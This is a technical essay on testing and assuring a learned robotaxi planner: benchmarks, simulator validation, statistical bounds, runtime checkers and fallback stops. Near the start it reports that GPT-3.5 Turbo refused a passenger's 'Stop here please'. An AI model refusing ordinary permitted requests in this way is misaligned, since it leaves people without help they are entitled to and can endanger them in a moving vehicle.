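*Alpamayo-R1* reasons before it acts and takes a tenth of a second, so Feakins and colleagues go too far in concluding that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for vehicles. The delays they report include more than a second of speech recognition, and results from general-purpose models are weak evidence about a model built to run in a car.

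When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not help, a refusal that would be cautious in a chat window but is dangerous in a moving car. In another case, the speech recognition returned an empty text for a request to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change lanes to the left. The researchers say that thirty requests are too few to estimate how often such errors happen. The models agreed with a simple keyword program in 57% to 70% of cases, but this agreement doesn't measure correctness, because the keyword program also made mistakes, such as changing lanes in response to "Please speed up".

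### Complete data and low test error

Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete data are impossible for most practical systems and expect engineers to explain why the gaps do not matter, but engineers can do this only for gaps they know about. The 300 combinations for the taxi include no cyclist towing a trailer, so the manufacturer could collect data for all of them and report full coverage without recording any such cyclist. Rapid development makes the problem worse because each change to the dataset requires a new analysis. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* calls the rapid change in driving systems a primary challenge.

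The inference from a low error rate to safe behaviour is even weaker. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images, in a system that follows the majority result from several images. With five images and independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if low sun causes the errors, all five results are likely to be wrong together, and voting adds almost no accuracy.

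On its own, SMIRK's pedestrian network missed 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured share was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high. The misses come in clusters, which prevent a car from braking in time.

Average errors hide the same danger in a planner. Suppose its trajectories differ from those of careful drivers by 10 centimetres on average over 1,000 passes. The difference may be 5 centimetres in 950 passes and 1.05 metres in the other 50. If those 50 errors are all towards the cyclist, a planned gap of 1.8 metres shrinks to 75 centimetres in one pass out of twenty.

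## Testing the planner and working out what the tests prove

Since a small average error can hide dangerous passes, testers have to count failures in whole manoeuvres. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that they should also state in advance what they are testing, define objective criteria and obtain results that others can reproduce. Driving on public roads remains necessary, but the traffic there is unpredictable and rarely produces the situations most likely to reveal a defect, so testers simulate or stage them.

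### From the ODD to a list of tests

For the taxi's overtaking manoeuvre, the work has six steps. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Derive scenarios from the ODD. The operating area has cyclists, oncoming traffic and streets with one lane in each direction, so the list must include overtaking a cyclist while a car approaches.
2. Give each scenario parameters and ranges. The cyclist rides at 8 to 25 km/h, 0.5 to 1.2 metres from the kerb, and swerves by up to 1 metre. The lane is 2.75 to 3.75 metres wide. The oncoming car starts 80 to 300 metres away and travels at 30 to 60 km/h.
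3. Choose the pass criteria before running any test. They come from the behaviour specification, for example a gap of at least 1.5 metres.
4. Simulate many combinations of values, especially near the point where the right decision changes from passing to waiting.
5. Repeat some of the tests on a track and on the road to find out whether the simulation was right.
6. Report the coverage, including what the tests left out.

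Ten values for each of the six parameters give a million combinations. Covering every pair of values takes only a hundred tests or somewhat more, but those tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a narrow lane, a swerve and an oncoming car.

Published lists of scenarios help with the first step but do not complete it. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, discusses what such lists contribute to covering the widest possible range of foreseeable situations. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* notes that the scenarios in the EU regulation mainly involve two actors, and adds vehicles that hide other road users or obstruct the manoeuvre. The taxi, the cyclist and the oncoming car make three actors, and a parked van would be a fourth. ISO's framework for scenario-based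 safety evaluation, which BSI publishes in Britain, applies only to limited-access highways. A newer standard in the same series, BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded situation and proposes a trajectory, which software compares with what the human driver did. The planner never drives. The usual measure is the average displacement error,

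ADE = (1/T) × (|p̂₁ − p₁| + |p̂₂ − p₂| + … + |p̂_T − p_T|),

where p̂ₜ is the planned position at time t and pₜ is the driver's. If the driver waited behind the cyclist and the planner proposes a lawful pass, the error is many metres although the plan is fine.

In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a real or simulated vehicle, so each of its actions changes the situation it faces next. Small errors can therefore accumulate, as they do on the road.

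Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop scores below come from tests in which simulated vehicles react to the planner.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
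|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small network with no information about other road users | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner | 64 | 72 |
| IDM, a hand-written rule for following the vehicle ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, an extension of IDM | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed | 84 | 92 |

The planner that best predicted the human drivers' trajectories could not detect other vehicles. It used only its own motion and the centre line of its route, and in closed-loop tests its errors could build up until it left the road. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score from 77 to 54.

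The clearest example is PDM-Hybrid, whose learned part changes only the section of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller never uses. This doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which counted both open-loop and closed-loop scores.

PDM-Closed's score of 92 needs some caution because the planner partly optimises for the test. It generates 15 candidate trajectories and picks one with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. The main result does not depend on this score, since plain IDM, which has no such function, also beat the learned planners. However, nuPlan gives every planner a perfect map and perfect perception, so the study provides little evidence of how any of them would perform with a real taxi's sensors.

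### What current benchmarks measure

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, replaces the distance from the human driver with checks on the planned trajectory. Its score is

NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A serious failure on either makes the score for that situation zero. TTC checks time to collision, C measures comfort and EP measures progress along the route.

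*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to test whether NAVSIM's checks predict driving better than displacement error does. It measures closed-loop driving with Bench2Drive, which runs planners on 220 short routes in the widely used CARLA simulator. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Across seven planners, the correlation between displacement error and Bench2Drive scores was −0.36. The ideal would be −1, since lower error should go with better driving, and chance could easily produce a correlation this weak. NAVSIM's checks look like a real improvement, but eight planners is a small sample, and the researchers could not rule out that the two benchmarks may have tested different versions of the same planner.

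Progress predicted the closed-loop ranking much better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). One reason is that all eight planners had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the protocol behind these results scores slow driving separately, so the cause is still unclear.

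How Bench2Drive combines results also matters to an assessor. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50. NAVSIM's extended score has a different weakness, because it does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the recorded driver also broke. If NAVSIM had a rule on clearance to cyclists, a planner could pass too closely without penalty wherever the recorded driver did.

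Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) object in *Fail2Drive* that CARLA benchmarks usually test planners on the kinds of scenario used to train them. They built 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other an unfamiliar version of it. For example, an animal replaces a pedestrian, or lorries block both lanes instead of one. Across seven learned models, the share of routes completed without an offence was on average 22.8% lower for the unfamiliar versions.

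PlanT 2.0 is the closest of the seven to the taxi's planner because it receives a list of objects instead of images. It did best on familiar routes, with 85.0% success, but fell to 58.0% on unfamiliar ones, the largest relative drop of the seven. Although it received the exact positions of obstacles, it did not learn to stop for a fully blocked road. A hand-written planner achieved 95.3% on the unfamiliar routes, but the researchers had extended it to cover those scenarios. Its result therefore proves that the routes are solvable, but not that hand-written rules generalise better.

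| Benchmark | Best result for a planner that uses sensors | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 93.5 out of 100 | Everything after the first 4 seconds, and other road users' reactions |
| Bench2Drive | Driving score of 89.2, and 71.4% of routes without an offence (different planners) | Scenarios unlike those in training |
| Fail2Drive | 61.1% of unfamiliar routes without an offence | Real images, and long journeys (the average route is 219 metres) |

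These scores date from April and May 2026. Later work has moved towards simulators that reconstruct real streets from camera recordings. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot and tests it on three such simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. AlpaSim's private leaderboard ranks planners with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Such an estimate can show which of two planners is better, but not how often the chosen one fails, which an assessor needs to know.

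Leading driving models also still struggle with basic manoeuvres, judging by the subtitle of *LaWanle* (2026), *Why Can't Leading Driving Models Make a Simple Turn?* No score in the table measures the gap left when passing a cyclist, which is the number that matters most for the taxi. The manufacturer can use benchmarks to choose between designs, but has to build its own tests to approve one.

### Whether to believe the simulator

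Simulated vehicles follow the laws of motion fairly easily. Simulated people are harder, and developers have three ways to model them.

Testers can replay a recording, as AlpaSim's challenge track does, so that other road users move exactly as they did when it was recorded. Their movements are realistic until the planner does something the recorded driver did not. If the planner makes the taxi wait where the human driver overtook, the recorded car behind may drive into it.

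They can write a rule. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, calculates a vehicle's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* the distance the driver wants to keep. The exponent δ sets how gradually the vehicle approaches its desired speed. A vehicle on an empty road speeds up to v₀, and one that gets closer than s* brakes. The formula has no term for looking at a phone or for moving sideways, so it can represent neither an inattentive oncoming driver nor a cyclist who swerves.

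Alternatively, testers can train a model on recordings of road users. The model may reproduce their hesitation and mistakes, but like a learned planner, it can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it needs testing too.

Dauner and colleagues also scored the original human drives, which got 94 out of 100 when all other road users followed the recording but only 80 when IDM controlled the other vehicles. The human driving was identical in both, so a planner's score in this simulator can change by 14 points because of how the other traffic is simulated.

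Guidance from the University of York requires engineers to validate a simulation before using it to justify less real-world testing. UN News reports that the UN texts set strict credibility criteria for virtual test tools. For driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) already has an annex on the subject.

Engineers validate the simulator by running the same scenario in it and on a track. Suppose they do this for 40 passes and find that the simulated gap is 5 centimetres too large on average, with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres. To be about 98% sure of a real gap of at least 1.5 metres, they should require a simulated gap of 1.5 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.71 metres. This correction holds only for conditions like those on the track. If every track test used a lane 3.5 metres wide, the simulator has not been validated for narrower lanes.

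Engineers should also check whether the real taxi fails in the cases where the simulated one failed, then look on the track for failures that the simulator missed, because agreement on ordinary tests that both taxis pass is not enough.

Track tests have their own problem of realism. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe the usual equipment: dummies on low self-driving platforms that a car can safely run over, and instruments that measure positions to within a centimetre. The dummies have to resemble real people in every way that affects the system, and somebody has to prove that they do. Otherwise a manufacturer could tune a vehicle to recognise the standard dummy while it still overlooks pedestrians in different clothes.

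### Coverage and UN Regulation No. 185

Coverage is the degree to which a set of tests represents the situations and required behaviours within the ODD. Regulation No. 185, still a draft, makes it part of approval. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page from a company that sells coverage software, quotes or paraphrases the main provisions:

- The manufacturer describes how it selected scenarios, including those in which the ADS has to start a fallback response (paragraph 7.3.2.14).
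- The safety case states the method, metrics and targets used to determine "reasonable ODD coverage" (7.3.2.16(a)).
- The testing evidence has to include conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD (8.3.1.4(g)).
- The assessor checks whether virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the manufacturer's claims (8.3.2.1.2).
- Coverage can refer both to the scenarios that go into the tests and to the competencies that the vehicle demonstrates (Annex 7, section 2.2).

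GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of UN working papers match the subjects of paragraphs 7.3.2.14 and 8.3.2.1.2 but do not reproduce the wording. Foretellix also cites a paragraph 5.3.2.13, a number that fits the safety-case chapter of GTR No. 26, but in the regulation that chapter is 7.3. A manufacturer should therefore quote from the UN text. Foretellix also tells readers that, under the regulation, miles driven are not evidence, which goes further than the provisions it quotes. Real-world tests are one of the three sources that the assessor has to consider, although a mileage figure alone would not show which situations the vehicle met.

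Covering scenarios is different from covering competencies. If the taxi's tests include 285 of the 300 combinations in its data requirements, scenario coverage is 95%. But if the planner waited behind the cyclist in 200 of those and overtook in only 85, the tests demonstrate safe overtaking in 28% of the 300 combinations. The 95% figure also doesn't account for how common each combination is in traffic.

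Engineers cannot combine the results of the three kinds of test just by adding up their totals. If they have tested a combination of conditions only in simulation, the result is weak evidence unless track or road tests have validated the simulator under similar conditions.

The European Commission has proposed guidance on how to judge all this, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Assessors can look at the operating environment, the behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, as well as how these depend on each other, but none of them is enough alone. The Commission's proposed guidance on paragraph 7.3.2.14 also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revised version drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for assessing sample size.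 This is a pity, because those methods can show that even a long run of successful tests may be weak evidence.

### How many clean passes are enough

Suppose the taxi fails in a share p of its passes, where a failure is a gap below 1.5 metres. If passes are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who observe n clean passes can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

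(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n.

A hundred test runs without a failure show only that the taxi fails in less than about 3% of cases. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 47,400 runs in total.

At 15 seconds each, 30,000 simulated passes take a little over five days on one computer running in real time. A test track with one pass every three minutes would need 1,500 hours. The hundred taxis from the earlier example, making 50 passes a day each, would complete 30,000 passes in six days, but at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 they would pass somebody too closely once every two days on average.

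Collisions have to be far rarer than close passes. To show that its vehicles collide with a cyclist less than once in 10 million passes, the manufacturer needs 30 million passes without a collision, which would take the same fleet more than 16 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial gives p = 1.09 / 100,000,000, and 3 / p is about 275 million miles. To cover that distance, a hundred cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for twelve and a half years without a death. This would show only that their death rate is probably no higher than the human one. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since the statistical error is roughly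 1.96 / √96 = 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

The 3/n rule depends on assumptions that simulated tests easily break. If engineers run each of the 300 combinations 100 times and the simulator gives the same result every time, they have 300 trials, not 30,000, and the bound is 1%. The trials must also include situations in the same proportions as real traffic. Thirty thousand passes with steady adults on wide streets are not evidence that the planner is safe around children on narrow ones. All the passes must also come from the same planner, so the count should start again whenever engineers fix a failure and retrain. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that requires manufacturers to analyse the causes of any collision during testing and show, before approval, how they dealt with the causes for which the ADS was responsible. This ensures a repair,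 but the passes from before the repair still don't count towards the bound.

The calculation also does not determine which failure rate is acceptable, and the 1 in 10,000 here is only an example. The JRC's guidance on the EU regulation has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria.

### Testing the rare cases on purpose

Most passes are uneventful, so most of the 30,000 tests reveal nothing. Engineers can save effort by testing the dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards.

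Suppose a cyclist swerves sharply in one pass out of 1,000, and the taxi fails only when this happens. A failure rate below 1 in 10,000 passes then means failing in fewer than 1 in 10 swerves. By the same calculation as before, the manufacturer needs 29 tests with a swerve and no failures, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones.

The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from the assumption that nothing goes wrong unless the cyclist swerves. If the manufacturer has to establish that by testing, it needs tens of thousands of passes without a swerve, which cancels the reduction. It can avoid those passes only with another argument, such as a proof that the planned trajectory always stays clear of a cyclist who rides straight.

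Importance sampling is a more general version of the method. Engineers choose how often each situation x appears in the tests, g(x), and weight every failure by how often it really occurs, f(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of f(x) / g(x) over all failures.

Suppose the engineers simulate 10,000 passes, half of them with a swerve. Each failure with a swerve has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the taxi fails 40 times, always during a swerve, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 125,000. Now suppose it also fails once without a swerve, in the part of the tests the engineers thought safe. That failure has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, which is about 25 times the combined weight of the other 40. It raises the estimate to roughly 1 in 4,800.

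The estimate also depends on f, which comes from observing cyclists. If sharp swerves are five times as common as f implies, the 40 failures alone correspond to a failure rate of 1 in 25,000. The simulator also has to be most accurate for violent swerves, for which engineers have the fewest recordings to check it against. Rare-event sampling reduces the number of tests, but an assessor then has to examine the frequencies, the simulator and the claim about ordinary passes.

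### Perturbations and attacks

A perturbation test changes the planner's input slightly and checks whether its driving remains acceptable. The taxi's perception may misplace the cyclist by up to 0.2 metres, so engineers can take a recorded situation and move the cyclist in the planner's input to many positions within 0.2 metres of the true one. Each time, the planner must keep the taxi at least 1.5 metres from the cyclist's true position.

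The planner should not waver between passing and waiting, and it should carry out either one safely, but a test should not require the same decision every time. If the planner may overtake only when the oncoming car is at least 160 metres away, moving that car from 161 metres to 159 should change the decision.

Other changes should have no effect. Fail2Drive includes scenarios with a traffic cone in the next lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement, where the planner should drive on. A planner that swerves for the cone has learned to associate cones with lane changes. The benchmark's most extreme test puts a wall across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four best learned models almost always completed the matching familiar routes but failed this test completely. One of them, TransFuser++, had lidar, which should detect the wall whatever is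 printed on it. Gerstenecker and colleagues also found a case in which the same model correctly detected a vehicle blocking its way but still planned to continue at full speed, a failure that a test of perception alone would have missed.

Engineers should separately test how the planner handles brief losses of information. Suppose the taxi is 15 metres behind the cyclist and an oncoming car is 120 metres away, too close for a pass. If perception loses the car for half a second and the planner pulls out at once, the car is 106 metres away when it reappears. Completing the pass would leave about 0.6 seconds to spare. To fall back behind the cyclist, the taxi would have to brake immediately at about 4.6 m/s². Engineers should test whether the planner does so, and consider whether it should have pulled out at all so soon after perception lost the car.

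An attacker could cause the same loss deliberately by interfering with the sensors, altering a road sign or sending the taxi false messages about other traffic. Security testers insert false objects, remove real ones and search for the smallest change that makes the planner fail. A false car in the oncoming lane only keeps the taxi behind the cyclist, but hiding a real one could cause a head-on crash.

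The 3/n rule does not apply to attacks. It describes failures that occur by chance, but an attacker who finds the one harmful change in a million will use it every time. Testers may well miss such a change even after 30,000 random perturbations without a failure. Security evidence therefore has to show how hard and how cleverly the testers searched, and it can become outdated when someone invents a better search method.

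### Situations that nobody listed

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Khan, writing about driver assistance, explains that engineers reduce known unsafe scenarios by testing them directly and look for unknown ones through systematic analysis and dedicated experiments. A simulator can generate millions of combinations, but only by varying parameters that somebody thought to include. The University of York's guidance says that tests against known conditions are less suited to showing that a system can handle unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

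Road driving can at least give an idea of how much is missing. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded encounters with cyclists into kinds, and 12 kinds occur exactly once, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder or one leading a dog. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 12 / 10,000. A fleet with 5,000 encounters a day would therefore meet about six new kinds daily.

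The estimate assumes that the recordings come from the streets and seasons in which the taxi will drive, and it changes if engineers define the kinds more finely. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new situations are. Most will be harmless, since a planner that leaves enough room for a cyclist will usually leave enough for one carrying a ladder. But Fail2Drive shows how badly a learned planner can react to something unfamiliar, and passing listed scenarios, however many, cannot establish a limit on how often that will happen.

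## Limiting the planner while it drives

No set of tests covers every situation, so engineers also limit the planner while it drives. The learned planner proposes a trajectory, and a simpler program, the checker, accepts it, corrects it or hands over to a fallback such as braking. The checker is a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the planner or its inputs on the road and can overrule the planner.

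*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. This design is attractive for a learned planner because a checker built from geometry and traffic rules is much easier to verify than a neural network.

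Companies have built variations on this design. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer in each car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. That layer uses AI, so it is not a small, provable program like the one in the original design. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end model with a safety-certified perception and planning system.

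### One planning cycle behind the cyclist

Suppose the taxi is 40 metres behind the cyclist, and an oncoming car is 200 metres away. Both motor vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h. One planning cycle could go as follows:

1. The planner proposes to pull out now, leave a gap of 1.8 metres and return to the lane 15 metres ahead of the cyclist.
2. The checker calculates that the taxi has to gain 40 + 6 + 15 = 61 metres, which takes 6.3 seconds. In that time the oncoming car comes 174 metres nearer, so the taxi would be back in its lane with 0.9 seconds to spare.
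3. The specification requires two seconds, so the checker rejects the trajectory.
4. The controller receives a fallback trajectory instead, which brakes at 2 m/s² until the taxi is as slow as the cyclist. With half a second to respond, the taxi ends up 11.5 metres behind the cyclist, and it keeps the safe following distance throughout.
5. A tenth of a second later, the planner makes its next proposal.

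If the only fault were a planned gap of 1.7 metres, the checker could shift the path 10 centimetres to the left. It would then have to repeat every test, because the shifted path would take up more of the oncoming lane.

The checker also has to reject a manoeuvre while the fallback is still possible. Once the taxi is alongside the cyclist, it can no longer stay behind. The checker should therefore accept a pass only if, at every point along the way, the taxi can safely complete it or drop back. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the feasibility of the fallback among the conditions that existing methods check before a vehicle carries out a manoeuvre.

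### When the planner keeps proposing

A checker can have a low error rate for single proposals and a high one for a whole manoeuvre. Wan and colleagues consider a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If the planner makes ten unsafe proposals in a row and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For fifty unsafe proposals, the number of proposals the taxi's planner makes in five seconds, the chance is 92%. The checker probably repeats many of its errors when it checks the same street in succession, which lowers these figures, but an assessor should still ask for the error rate over a whole encounter.

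The paper's remedy is to first determine which trajectories are safe in every situation the sensors cannot rule out, and then accept only those. The pass described above requires about 230 metres to the oncoming car. If perception places the car at 240 metres with an error of up to 15 metres, the car could be only 225 metres away, so the checker rejects every pass the planner proposes.

Wan and colleagues prove that, with such a checker, the probability of breaking the safety requirement during a drive of T steps is at most

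Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the estimated range, εₜ is the probability that the checker gets the set of safe trajectories wrong at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the fallback and other design assumptions. The formula has no term for the planner, so the manufacturer could retrain the planner without repeating this part of the safety argument. The planner must have no way to control the vehicle except through the checker, and the checker must not relax its rules because the planner reports high confidence. The paper contains no driving experiments. For a taxi, Γ is the difficult term because it includes every time perception misses a car altogether.

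The paper also proves a limit on any checker:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

For the taxi, α is the probability of accepting a pass when a car is coming, and β is the probability of refusing one when the road is clear. The value δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a bend hides the road, δ is 0, so a checker that accepts 90% of passes when the road is clear must also accept at least 90% when a car is coming. The solution is to choose an action that is safe in both cases, which here means waiting.

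### Monitoring more than the trajectory

A trajectory check relies on the planner and its inputs working roughly as they did in testing, so other monitors look for signs that they don't.

One monitor checks the taxi's location, the weather, the time of day and the state of the sensors against the ODD. It needs to tolerate some brief errors. Under the European Commission's 2026 rules for automated parking, a vehicle that only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a temporary positioning error, may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside. But recognised misuse or damage must lead directly to a safe stop.

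Another monitor measures how closely the inputs resemble the training data. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several methods, including the autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a sign that the scene may be unfamiliar. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend both detecting unfamiliar inputs and checking that outputs are plausible, because a network can assign high confidence to a detection of a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

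Engineers can also monitor the planner's uncertainty. If it assigns probabilities pᵢ to its candidate manoeuvres, a common measure is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Probabilities of 95% for waiting and 5% for passing give 0.20, while 50% each gives 0.69, the maximum for two options. A high value just before the taxi pulls out is a reason to stay behind.

Unfamiliarity and uncertainty are not the same as danger. A planner can be confident and wrong about an ordinary cyclist, and SMIRK's safety cage rejected many correct detections of a construction worker because he looked unfamiliar.

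### How many alarms are false

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, measured both missed failures and false alarms. Their framework, FAME, turns requirements written in signal temporal logic into small monitoring programs. They tested it on a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The detector was required to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

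In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without giving any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. In one of these, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm because a person at close range had vanished. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

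These are good results from a small test. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 79% and 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. If each run had covered a kilometre, that would be up to 36 false alarms per 1,000 kilometres. The test counted only failures that broke the monitor's own rule, and it did not measure whether a vehicle would have responded in time.

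When dangerous situations are rare, most of the alarms in a taxi service can be false even if the false-alarm rate is rather low. Suppose dangerous unfamiliar situations occur once per 10,000 kilometres on average, and the monitor detects 95% of them but raises one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres. Over 10,000 kilometres, it raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and 10 false ones, so a taxi that stops at every alarm makes about ten unnecessary stops for each justified one. A hundred such taxis, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would on average make 20 unnecessary stops a day and still miss one dangerous situation every ten days.

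Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 2 per 10,000 kilometres but lowers the detection rate to 80%. Over that distance, the vehicle makes 8 fewer false stops, but the monitor misses an additional 0.15 dangerous situations. The change reduces total harm only if missing a dangerous situation is less than about 53 times (8 / 0.15) as harmful as a false stop. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate how dangerous false stops are.

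### Choosing where and how to stop

Suppose a false alarm makes the taxi brake from 50 km/h at 7 m/s². A car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. The car hits the taxi at about 27 km/h. If the taxi had braked at 2 m/s², the same driver could have stopped in time. A taxi that stops halfway through overtaking may also block the oncoming lane, and stopping on a level crossing is more dangerous than driving on.

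Yang and Wang distinguish three responses to an alarm. A fail-safe system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup that can continue driving, and a fail-degraded system continues more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. The right response depends on what still works and where the vehicle is. The table gives example responses for the taxi.

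| Problem | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An oncoming car is too close for a pass | Everything | Stay behind the cyclist |
| The scene ahead looks unfamiliar | Sensors, steering and brakes | Slow down, increase distances and check again |
| Rain is approaching the limit of the ODD | Everything, for the moment | Drive to a parking bay before the rain gets heavier |
| The main computer fails | A backup computer with fewer sensors | Pull over to the kerb at low speed |
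| All forward sensors fail | Steering, brakes and the last known free path | Brake in the lane and switch on the hazard lights |

Choosing between a nearby stop and a better one further away also means comparing risks. To reach a parking bay 150 metres ahead at 20 km/h, the taxi must drive for 27 seconds with whatever sensors still work. Stopping in the lane avoids that drive, but the taxi may stand in traffic for half an hour until somebody collects it.

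The UN rules leave part of this open. The UN calls the state a "mitigated risk condition". A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists collisions, faults and leaving the ODD among the reasons for entering it, and raises questions about how it is defined, how to assess the risk, and what the vehicle must do afterwards. In April, SAE pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other road users during the fallback. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. If the reporting gap remains, a taxi could stop just behind a blind bend and its manufacturer would not have to report the stop on that ground. Another British paper suggests considering requirements for what the system does when expected remote support does not arrive.

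### Errors the checker shares or cannot detect

If a checker gets its list of objects from the same perception system as the planner, it will approve a pass into a car that the system has missed. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous pass once in 1,000 encounters and the checker misses 1% of those. If the errors are independent, a dangerous pass gets through once in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the planner's errors come from perception faults that the checker shares, the rate is about once in 2,000, or 50 times as high. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend safety monitors but warn against assuming that failures are independent. They want engineers to measure how far failures coincide, by experiment where possible.

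*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how much a separate source of perception can help. It added safeguards one at a time to SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end driving model, and tested each version on Fail2Drive.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With additional perception for the checker | 74.0% | 0.050 |
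| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, but with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The additional perception nearly halved the remaining collisions and prevented unnecessary interventions. It included lidar, which SparseDriveV2 does not use, and detectors for pedestrians and obstacles. The team had trained these detectors for this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar streets.

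A monitor can also work perfectly but miss a failure because its rules are incomplete. In both failures that FAME missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered this. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can test that rule in a simulator, where they know what each object is, but a monitor on the road would need another sensor or detector to check whether a "statue" is actually a pedestrian.

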